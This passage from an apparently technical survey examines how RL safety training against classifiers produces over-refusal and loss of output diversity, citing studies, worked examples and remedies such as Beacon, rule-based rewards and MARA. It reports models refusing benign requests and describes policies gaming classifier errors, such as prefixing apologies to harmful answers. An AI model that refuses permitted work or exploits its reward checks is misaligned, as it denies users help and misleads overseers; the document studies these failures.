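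Safety training can also make a model less helpful without policy gradients. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, used DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of outputs. A model trained only on safety pairs scored 96.9 for harmlessness in its generated text but only 4.3 for helpfulness, while a model trained only on helpfulness pairs scored 11.0 for helpfulness. The safety-trained model failed to write a simple Python loop when asked.

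Whether a model collapses into refusal also depends on its size and on the classifier. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, rewarded language models for outputs that a guard model could classify confidently, whether as safe or unsafe. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on benign prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24 on a scale of 1 to 4, while three larger models became slightly more helpful. One of those three became less helpful when Ball and Haupt replaced the guard model with either of two smaller classifiers.

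The guard already classified 99% of the small model's benign answers with high confidence, so changing them could barely increase the reward. When the model collapsed, refusals probably spread from harmful prompts to benign ones through the shared weights, which would fit Ball and Haupt's explanation that the model lacked capacity.

### When a model stops answering

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of spread for factual questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns $-\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability $q$ of being right, its average reward for answering is $m=(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$, so it should answer only when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

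Suppose the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is adjustable and σ is the logistic function, and that $v_0$ is the base model's value of $v$. The gradient of the KL-penalised objective with respect to $v$ is

$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, the second comes from the KL penalty, and the factor outside multiplies both. When the model answers once in a thousand times, that factor is about 0.001, so the reward and the penalty do little to make it answer more often. The penalty also has an upper limit. If the base model answers 88% of the time, the penalty for never answering is log(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats, or 0.02 of reward at β = 0.01.

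This matters little if every question has its own $v$, because training then settles at $v_0+m/\beta$, and for small $\beta$ the model answers the questions it should. It becomes a problem when questions share parameters and answering all of them would lose points on average. Training on the hard questions then lowers the shared parameters, and the model stops answering the easy ones too.

Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a designated first token to mark whether the model would answer or abstain. On 500 questions that the model usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter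 model stopped answering just as fast, but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

The analysis carries over to refusals only in part. Under a safety label, a refusal scores 1 and an answer scores its approval rate $q$, so answering instead of refusing changes the reward by $m=q-1$, which is never positive. This is worse than the factual case, where some questions push the model towards answering. Even with separate parameters for each prompt, a small gap in approval rate shifts the optimum towards refusal when β is small. Adding a reward for helpfulness makes $m$ positive on some prompts, which restores the situation Che and colleagues analysed.

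They did not test free-form refusals. Many refusals begin with the same few words, which may act much like the designated token. But a model can also leave out the dangerous part of an answer or decline halfway through. These intermediate responses might help it move from refusing back to answering, a path it lacks when it must either answer or abstain.

A forward KL penalty would keep pushing the policy back toward answering, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero. In a real run, though, an estimate of the penalty from the policy's own samples would depend on answers the policy almost never produces.

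GRPO also divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can erase the difference between a mild and a severe penalty. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals with a reward of 0. The eighth response gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is a helpful answer worth +1, and −2.65 if it is an unsafe answer worth −10. Helpful and unsafe answers therefore get equal weight in these groups, even if the developer meant an unsafe answer to count ten times as much. Che and colleagues show that this lowers the threshold for answering from $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ to one half whenever answers are rare.

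### Separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts

One remedy is to include benign prompts and reward something other than safety on them. Kim and colleagues kept the moderation score for harmful prompts, added harmless and ambiguous prompts, and scored responses to those with a general model of response quality. They report a better balance between safety and refusal than with one quality score for all prompts. On harmful prompts, any response with a harm score below 0.1 earns a reward of exactly 1, so the reward doesn't rank responses within that range.

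Beacon, a method for reasoning models by Chen and colleagues, uses scores between 0 and 1 for safety, utility and honesty. The reward on a harmful prompt is the safety score. On a benign prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. Suppose a needless refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.7 for honesty, and a good answer scores 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. A reward based only on safety would favour the refusal, but Beacon gives the refusal 0.60 and the good answer 0.92. Beacon also applies a KL penalty on benign prompts only, which keeps the policy close to its old behaviour on those prompts while letting it change freely on harmful ones.

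The table shows how often models refused the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which are harmless questions that look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" "Refusal training" is DirectRefusal, a supervised method. The last column shows how much ordinary GRPO reduced harmful responses on HarmBench.

| Model | Before training | Refusal training | GRPO | Beacon | HarmBench improvement under GRPO |
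|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 32.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 37.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 7.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 1.2% | 43.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% | 25.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 50.0% | 25.6% | 0.4% | 33.6 points |

GRPO caused little over-refusal on the Qwen3 models, but it also did little to make them safer on HarmBench. Across the four models, over-refusal rose as safety improved. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but a low over-refusal rate clearly means more when training has made the model safer. Beacon meets that condition on three of the four models. On the fourth, GRPO had a slightly lower HarmBench error, but Beacon did much better on the other two harmful benchmarks.

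Both of Beacon's changes seem to reduce over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, over-refusal was 14.4% with neither change, 7.8% with only the KL penalty, 6.6% with only the separate rewards, and 1.2% with both. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists an average safety error of 2.36% for the run with 14.4% over-refusal, which is impossible if the average includes over-refusal, as it does in the main results.

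Beacon's design protects benign answers better than variety on harmful prompts. With a graded safety score and no KL penalty, a policy gets the highest reward on a harmful prompt by always giving the top-scoring response. Beacon also trains on one safe reference answer for each harmful prompt, which may pull the policy towards that answer. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the unsafe responses, but not of the safe ones.

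*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded refusals of unsafe requests and answers to safe ones in models that handle both images and text. On a test of oversensitivity, the refusal rate of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 27.0% to 24.3%, whereas supervised training on VLGuard, a safety dataset, raised it to 98.3%. But the SafeGRPO reward detects refusals by matching words such as "sorry" and "cannot", so on unsafe requests a single stock refusal is enough to earn that part of the reward.

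The weights of the reward terms also matter. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward with separate terms for safety, helpfulness and over-refusal. When the safety and over-refusal terms had about equal weight, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final version gives safety much more weight.

### Classifier errors on new outputs

The problem described so far can occur even if the classifier is always right, since a refusal is safe. The classifier's mistakes cause a separate problem. Developers measure its accuracy on existing texts, but training changes which texts the policy produces, and the classifier may be much less accurate on the new ones.

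*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of an ICML 2025 paper, gives the mathematics behind this. If a bad policy produces only outputs that are very rare in the reward model's training data, then some reward model has a low average error on that data and still makes the bad policy optimal. One such model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's outputs, which it scores higher. Because those outputs are so rare, the higher scores barely change the average error.

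Suppose harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space make up one in 10,000 of a classifier's test texts. A classifier that approves all of them and makes no other mistakes is 99.99% accurate. A policy that writes only such answers would have a 100% approval rate, even though all its answers would be harmful.

A low enough error does guarantee a good policy if the data gives every possible output some probability. But how low depends on the probability of the rarest output, and there are so many possible texts that the required error is too low to reach in practice. Both results concern the worst case. They show that test accuracy alone can't guarantee safety, but not how often ordinary training produces such a classifier or how often a policy ends up producing outputs that the classifier misjudges.

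Some classifier mistakes may be common. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models use the wording of a refusal as a shortcut when judging whether a response is harmful. A policy trained against such a guard could learn to put an apology in front of a harmful answer.

Ball and Haupt expect errors elsewhere, close to the classifier's threshold. They argue that training a model to avoid a filter moves its outputs to just inside the safe side, where small errors change the verdict. This is most plausible when the reward depends only on the classifier's label, because an output with a 55% probability of being safe then gets the same reward as one with 99%, and nothing pushes it further from the threshold. Their experiments train models with a reward for staying away from the threshold and mainly compare them with untrained models, so they don't show how much ordinary training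 moves outputs towards the threshold.

### What a score between 0 and 1 limits

Lukas extends the negative result to training with a penalty for diverging from the base model. In that setting, the faulty reward model gives the bad outputs very large rewards, which outweigh the penalty. A classifier can't give such large rewards because its score never exceeds 1.

When the reward is the classifier's label and training includes a KL penalty, a harmful text that the classifier wrongly approves gets the same reward as a good answer, so at the optimum their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base model. If the classifier approves half of the base model's outputs, the probability of any approved output can at most double. If one in a million of the base model's outputs is a wrongly approved harmful text, at most two in a million will be after training.

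This protection weakens when the classifier rarely approves the base model's outputs. If only one output in a million passes and half of those approvals are mistakes, half of the filtered model's outputs are harmful. The protection also depends on training reaching the optimum. A policy that always exploits the same mistake has a perfect approval rate, so without a KL penalty it scores the same as a safe policy that is always approved. With a very small penalty, the scores may differ too little to affect training.

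A reward ceiling of 1 does not stop a very small β from magnifying differences between raw scores, so a meaningless trick that scores 0.9999 could still displace a good answer that scores 0.95. The ceiling also limits only the reward, so a text that scores 1 can still be extremely harmful.

### Wrongly rejected text

Classifiers also reject acceptable text, which can reduce variety more directly than wrongly approving harmful text. Two 2021 studies of detoxification, which aims to stop language models from producing toxic language, found that it degraded models more on some kinds of text than on others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues) found that the methods made models worse at handling African-American English and text that mentions minority groups. It traced this to toxicity datasets that wrongly associate such language with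 toxicity. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues) also found poorer coverage of text about marginalised groups and of their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about texts it still scored as toxic.

The size of the loss depends on how precisely the policy can respond to the classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 30% of acceptable answers that mention a minority group and 3% of other acceptable answers. A policy that could remove exactly the rejected answers would reduce the ratio of answers that mention a minority group to other answers by about 28%. If the policy can only make each kind more or less common as a whole, the 0.27 difference in average reward applies to every answer. The ratio then falls by 93% at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 answers that mention a minority group practically disappear.

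Recent guard models still perform much better for some groups of users than for others, though the clearest figures compare languages, not dialects. The Qwen team measured how well guards recognise harmful responses. They used the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model, in its strict mode, scored 78.4 in English and 77.2 in Arabic, so a large gap isn't inevitable. An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error is more common, so a developer would need to check false alarms separately before using a guard as a reward.

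Human judgements can introduce similar errors. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. A language model trained with a reward model fitted to those rankings could learn to give the number in every answer.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards partly in response to errors of this kind. Developers divide prompts into those that call for a firm refusal, those that call for a gentle one (such as requests about self-harm), and those the model should answer. A language model grades whether statements such as "the response apologises" or "the response criticises the user" are true. For each group of prompts, developers specify which combinations of these statements are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable.

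Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality for each prompt, then fitted the weight of each statement in the reward so that better responses would receive a higher total reward than worse ones. The total includes the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. They needed new human labels for only 518 responses, and used those labels to refine the grading model's instructions.

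Members of the team then compared the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules removed more than half of the unsafe responses and added about one refusal per hundred safe requests. The model trained on human rankings gave no unsafe responses but refused 15% of safe requests, even after the team had corrected the data used for its first model, which refused everything. Only 70 prompts called for a firm refusal, so the exact differences in safety are uncertain.

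The grading model has to be accurate enough. In tests on labelled responses, the largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 44%, and larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. The rules are also designed to narrow the policy. For a mid-sized model, the share of firm refusals in the ideal style rose from 0% with helpfulness training alone to 77% with the rules. This reduces variety in wording but doesn't remove any useful answers.

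### Joining safety with helpfulness

A rule that defines refusal as the ideal response leaves out safe ways to help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's approach for GPT-5, which computes the reward by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

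Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores penalizes a low score on either more than averaging them does. Suppose a detailed dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a bare refusal scores 1 and 0.1, and a general answer without the dangerous details scores 1 and 0.7. The averages are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.85, so the dangerous answer scores almost as well as the refusal. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.7, so the dangerous answer gets no reward, and the refusal gets little unless no better answer is possible.

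Yuan and colleagues compared this with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with the rest tied. On malicious prompts, an automatic grader scored the new model's safe responses more than one point higher for helpfulness, on average, on a four-point scale. The new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its failures there were probably less severe.

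Zhang and colleagues reach a similar balance without sampling from the policy during training. They assign each pair of responses a target preference that depends on both safety and helpfulness, then train the model to match it. The resulting model scored 13.3 for helpfulness and 95.2 for harmlessness. A model trained with ordinary DPO on a mix of safety and helpfulness data scored 14.7 and 39.7.

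Combined rewards reduce needless refusals, but they also rank safe answers against each other. When β is small, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answer, just as it does with raw safety scores. The model may stop refusing and still give everyone nearly the same helpful answer. None of these comparisons measured whether that happened. A developer could avoid the ranking by giving a reward of 1 to every answer that is both safe and helpful enough, and 0 to everything else, including needless refusals. The optimum would then keep the base model's proportions among the safe, helpful answers.

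## How the loss of diversity has been measured

Approval rates, helpfulness ratings and win rates score one output at a time, so a model can do well on them while giving nearly the same answer every time. To detect mode collapse, researchers must compare outputs with each other. Their conclusions depend on whether they compare wording or meaning, and on whether they sample many outputs from a single prompt or one output from each of many prompts.

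### Why scores for single outputs miss collapse

Moving probability from one approved output to another leaves the approval rate unchanged, so taking more samples won't reveal the change. Average helpfulness has the same blind spot when two outputs are equally helpful. A measure of variety has to look at two or more samples together. The simplest is the collision probability,

$$C=\sum_y p(y)^2,$$

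which is the chance that two independent samples are identical. In the toy example with four approved outputs, it is 0.25 for the model that lost only its unsafe output and 0.94 for the collapsed model. Both have a 100% approval rate.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that a model can often get the highest scores for accuracy, pass@k and win rate by repeating one good answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. More than 10% of the people were called Astrid. A rule gave a reward of 1 to any output in the right format. DPO training that preferred valid outputs to invalid ones narrowed the choices further, especially when the training samples came from the current model instead of a fixed set. The rule rewarded all valid outputs equally, so this narrowing can't come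 from a reward that ranks some valid outputs above others.

Quality can also rise while variety falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that an automatic judge preferred stories from fully trained versions of the language model Olmo 3 to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a similar case, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while output diversity fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

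### Measures of wording and measures of meaning

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The model's probabilities for the next token | Whether different tokens lead to different answers |
| Distinct word sequences | Runs of one to five words across samples | Repetition of one idea in new words |
| Embedding similarity | Vectors that represent each output's meaning | Small changes of wording that reverse the advice |
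| Logical comparison | Whether outputs contradict or imply each other | The difference between real disagreement and incoherence |
| Pass@k | Whether any of k attempts succeeds | All loss of variety, if every attempt succeeds |

Suppose one model always refuses, choosing at random among four openings, four ways of declining and four endings. It can produce 64 equally likely texts of about ten tokens each. A second model can produce only four equally likely texts of about 50 tokens each. One refuses, one explains the risk, one offers a safer alternative and one suggests whom to ask for help.

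| | 64 wordings of one refusal | Four different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over texts | 4.16 | 1.39 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Chance that two samples have the same words | 1.6% | 25% |
| Chance that two samples have the same meaning | 100% | 25% |
| Effective number of meanings | 1 | 4 |

The model that always refuses looks about 15 times as varied as the other when measured by token entropy, although a user would learn nothing more by asking it a question twice. A developer who monitored only token entropy would wrongly prefer the model that always refuses.

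Real models show the same pattern. On the story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues' measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for one of the trained models, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model told more similar stories in more varied wording. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning of mathematical models increased the number of plausible next tokens but reduced the variety of answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that supervised and reward-based training affect token-level and output-level diversity differently.

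Very low token entropy can still be a useful warning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) used the MATH-500 benchmark to compare models from three stages of supervised training. The most heavily trained model had an entropy of 0.024 and solved 15.8% of problems at the first attempt, while a moderately trained one had an entropy of 0.184 and solved 15.2%. Extra attempts added 15.3 percentage points for the moderately trained model but only 11.2 for the heavily trained one, a difference the first-attempt scores didn't show. The least trained model had the highest entropy, 0.281, but gained only 13.7 points, so more entropy doesn't always mean more useful variety.

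Embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. The Vendi score, which Karouzos and colleagues used, turns the similarities among $n$ outputs into an effective number of different outputs. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by $n$, the score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

Two identical outputs count as 1, and two completely dissimilar ones as 2. If the similarity is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the pair counts as 1.22. But the result depends on the quality of the embeddings, which may miss the detail that separates a safe instruction from a dangerous one.

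### One prompt or many

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish two kinds of diversity that other studies often mix. To measure per-input diversity, they sample several outputs for each prompt, calculate the diversity of each set, and average the results. To measure across-input diversity, they take one output for each prompt and calculate the diversity of the whole collection.

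Repeatedly sampling a single prompt measures per-input diversity, which is zero both for a model that gives each prompt one carefully tailored answer and for a model that gives every prompt the same refusal. The difference between these models matters a lot for safety, because the tailored model may still be useful. Comparing answers across prompts distinguishes them, but this across-input diversity can stay high even after the model has lost all but one of its safe answers to each prompt.

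### SuperHF and Kirk's study

Two studies from 2023 were early attempts to measure a loss of variety that people had mostly described through examples. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) trained the model at each step on whichever of its sampled outputs a preference model (a reward model fitted to human choices) scored highest.

Mukobi and colleagues measured collapse with METEOR, a score for comparing a machine translation with a reference text. They scored pairs of completions for prompts from the same dataset, which mainly tests variety across prompts. Two runs started from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and differed only in the weight of the KL penalty. The run with a weight of 0 reached the highest reward, but its completions became very similar to one another. With a weight of 0.35, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and similarity hardly changed from the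 base model. Common patterns among their collapsed models included an apology with a refusal, a false claim to work in technical support, and irrelevant platitudes at the end of an answer.

This is good evidence that a KL penalty can preserve variety, at least when the reward is a graded score and selection is repeated. The weight of 0.35 isn't comparable with the $\beta$ values used in policy gradient methods, because SuperHF adds a forward KL penalty to a supervised loss instead of subtracting a reverse KL penalty from the reward. METEOR mostly compares words, so a model that answered every prompt with a rewording of the same refusal might look less collapsed than it was.

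Kirk and colleagues used a broader set of measures. They trained the same size of LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first on human-written summaries and then with PPO on a preference model, with $\beta=0.05$. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. PPO greatly reduced per-input diversity in both word sequences and embeddings. The loss across inputs was much smaller, and the logical comparison showed no meaningful difference per input or across inputs. In word sequences and embeddings, best-of-16 sampling with the same preference model had across-input diversity similar to or higher than the supervised model's, so the preference model alone can't explain PPO's loss of across-input diversity.

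Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences in diversity. The researchers suspected the measures, which work best on short outputs, and noted that PPO also makes outputs longer. Finding no collapse in long answers with these measures is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

Kirk and colleagues found that per-input diversity fell when they increased the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$, which conflicts with SuperHF. In theory, the optimal policy approaches the supervised model as the penalty grows, so a heavy enough penalty should restore that model's diversity. Diversity needn't rise steadily along the way, since a graded reward can slightly even out a distribution before narrowing it. But the fall more likely resulted from how PPO trained the model than from the objective itself. Raising $\beta$ is therefore not a dependable remedy unless the developer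 checks that diversity improves.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model across its training stages. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6. The Think models were trained to reason before answering, using 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct models were trained to answer directly, using a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO that had no KL penalty. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

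The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On average, the stages before reinforcement learning caused most of the loss of diversity. Developers who train against a classifier usually start from a model that has already been through those stages, so even a perfect KL penalty would preserve only the diversity that model still had.

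Some results differ greatly from the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The small loss in RL-Zero may partly reflect weak training. RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. As in the image-model comparisons, a method that changes the model less will usually look better at preserving variety.

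The −38 in the table combines a loss of 62 with a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues plausibly attribute the different patterns to the training data, but Instruct training started from the Think model after its supervised stage, so the two lines differ in more than data. They also suggest that removing the KL penalty may help preserve diversity. None of their reinforcement-learning runs had a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of removing it from the effect of skipping the earlier stages.

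*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* gives a different ranking. It compared existing mathematical models and found that reinforcement learning reduced answer diversity much more than supervised fine-tuning did, although both reduced it. Supervised fine-tuning also raised pass@k, presumably because the examples came from a stronger model and taught new solutions. The two studies give little support to any general claim that one type of training causes the collapse. The starting model, the examples and the amount of training all seem to matter.

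Loss of variety can also spread between prompts. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that models gave during reinforcement learning with an answer checker. The trained models tried fewer different answers than the base model, even on questions they had never solved. Every answer to those questions had failed, so the rewards for them gave no reason to favor some answers over others. The loss of variety probably spread from other questions through the model's shared weights, as when refusals spread from harmful prompts to benign ones.

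### Variety among acceptable outputs

A fair test of mode collapse has to separate the removal of bad outputs from a loss of diversity among good ones, as Yu and colleagues' entropy formula does.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured the diversity of generated programs. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs per task from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs had the same meaning if they gave identical results on all the inputs. The main measure was the number of valid programs with different meanings, divided by the number of samples.

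Models trained on preferences produced a larger number of distinct valid programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning. An embedding measure that ignored validity rated the preference-trained models as less diverse than the other two. Among valid programs, the preference-trained models also produced more repeats than the supervised ones. For example, out of 32 programs each, a base model might write eight valid ones, all different in meaning, while a trained model writes 28 valid ones with 14 different meanings. The trained model produces more distinct valid programs, but half of its valid programs are repeats.

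Both results are useful for a safety classifier. A user who wants several safe answers cares about the number of distinct approved outputs per sample. A developer who wants to know whether training narrowed the policy has to compare equal numbers of approved outputs from before and after training, since a larger sample will usually contain more repeats.

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues similarly separated the loss of diversity among correct outputs from the loss due to fewer mistakes. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss of embedding diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs. The figure was 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming benchmark and less than 10% for another. So how much of a fall in diversity is harmful, rather than a side effect of fewer mistakes, can depend on the task.

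A developer could apply this to safety by grouping approved outputs by kind of answer. If $m_k$ of $m$ approved outputs are of kind $k$, an estimate of the chance that two approved outputs are of the same kind is

$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_k m_k(m_k-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

Suppose 16 approved outputs from the base model include six refusals, five warnings and five safer alternatives. The estimate is 0.29, or an effective number of 3.4 kinds. If training changes the counts to 12, 3 and 1, the estimate rises to 0.58 and the effective number falls to 1.7. The approval rate can't show this change. The weak point is the grouping, because a person or another model has to decide when two answers are really different.

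### Too little diversity and too much

Most studies look for a fall in diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), Skobelev, Fithian and Han instead compare a model with a target, such as the answers people give to a survey. They divide the model's collision probability by the target's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the target, a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than the target.

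Four small instruction-following models from the Gemma and Qwen families were trained on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 is the human level and higher values mean the answers are too uniform. After about 3,000 examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey. Very small training sets could raise the ratio. The fourth model started close to the human level, but on one survey its ratio rose to 2.2 early in training before recovering.

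For programming problems, the measure was how similar two programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, the Gemma models were too uniform and the Qwen models too varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved the ratios for all four models towards 1, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity.

The study also proves that the collision probabilities of the target $p$ and the model $q$ can't be too far apart if the forward KL divergence is small:

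$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If the target has four equally likely answers and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the model's collision probability is between 0.15 and 0.35, so its effective number of answers is between 2.9 and 6.7. The guarantee is much weaker for varied targets. With 1,000 equally likely answers and the same divergence, the effective number could fall to about 10 without violating the bound. At 1 nat or more, the bound is uninformative. The divergence over whole paragraphs can easily be that large, so the bound is most useful for short answers such as survey responses.

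A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that the model gives each answer as often as people do. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that reverses the proportions has the same collision probability. A model can also match its target and still be repetitive if the target is repetitive. For safety training, the result is encouraging for fine-tuning on a large, varied set of approved outputs, but not if nearly all the approved outputs are refusals. The training used no reward, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model keeps learning from a classifier's judgments of its own samples.

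### How far the evidence applies to safety classifiers

Very little of this evidence comes from models trained with a classifier of unsafe text. SuperHF and the study by Kirk and colleagues used preference models, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could mostly verify, and Lanchantin and colleagues used a check on format. The closest case is *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which found that training a generator on a toxicity classifier's score could cause mode collapse even with added rewards for novelty. Studies of safety training more often report refusal rates, which measure how common refusals become but not how varied the other answers are.

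Answer checkers and safety classifiers both give yes-or-no verdicts that don't rank the outputs they approve, so narrowing among correct answers is fairly good evidence that a safety label alone won't preserve variety. The size of the loss doesn't carry over, because a correct answer to one mathematics problem is usually wrong for the next. A checker therefore penalizes a model that gives every prompt the same answer, while a safety classifier may approve the same refusal every time. Studies of mathematics could therefore understate how much variety a safety-trained model would lose across prompts.

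Preference models are a better comparison for a classifier's raw probability, since both give graded scores. But a preference model usually separates good answers by style and helpfulness, whereas a classifier may score all of them close to 1. At the same penalty weight, the preference model will probably narrow the range of useful answers more. Collapse under a preference model is therefore not evidence about the effect of a safety label, because the model's ranking of good answers could have caused it.

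None of these language-model studies compared a method that backpropagates through the judge with one that learns only from its scores at the same reward level, so they can't show whether using the judge's gradient makes collapse worse.

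## Methods that keep approved outputs varied

Most proposed remedies for lost variety address one of two causes. Some change the rewards so that the optimum is a more varied distribution. Others keep the filtered model as the target but change how training measures the policy's distance from it, which matters when ordinary training can't reach that target. All of them need only the classifier's scores, so developers can use them even when it provides no gradient.

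### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

A KL penalty preserves whatever imbalance the base model had among approved outputs. MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), the method that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, removes the imbalance by paying more for good outputs that the base model rarely produces. Under the tilted distribution, two outputs are equally likely when the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their base probabilities. MARA therefore picks one good output $z$ that the base model finds likely, the anchor, and gives each other good output $y$ the reward

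$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{a(z)}{a(y)}.$$

In an earlier example, the base model gave a stock refusal 99 times for every safe, useful answer, and filtering preserved that ratio. With the refusal as the anchor and β = 0.1, MARA adds 0.1 × log 99, or about 0.46, to the reward for the useful answer. Each of the two approved answers then has a probability of about 50% at the optimum. At β = 0.001 the bonus is only 0.0046, but the optimal split is the same because a smaller β makes the optimum more sensitive to differences in reward.

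When MARA's reward is substituted into the KL-penalised objective, the base model's probability cancels for every good output, leaving only $-\beta\log q(y)$, an entropy bonus. The objective therefore no longer penalises good outputs for being far from the base model, though it still penalises rejected ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules, with either direction of the KL penalty. It takes little extra compute, since a run with a KL penalty already calculates the base model's probability for each sample. Long texts complicate the method. If each token lowers the log-probability by about 0.5 nats, an answer with 100 more tokens than the anchor has a log-probability about 50 nats lower. At β = 0.1, MARA would add a bonus of 5 to that answer's reward, five times the reward for approval.

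### Dividing rewards by frequency

Inverse probability scaling counters self-reinforcement, the advantage an approved answer gains from being sampled more often. Sinha and colleagues cancel this advantage by dividing each reward by the answer's probability, which they estimate from the answer's share of the current group of samples.

Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one approved answer five times, a second approved answer once, and two rejected outputs. The first answer's share is 5/8, so each copy's reward becomes 1/0.625 = 1.6. The second answer's share is 1/8, so its reward becomes 8. Summed over its copies, each approved answer earns a total of 8. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

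| | Times sampled | Scaled reward | Ordinary advantage | Advantage after scaling |
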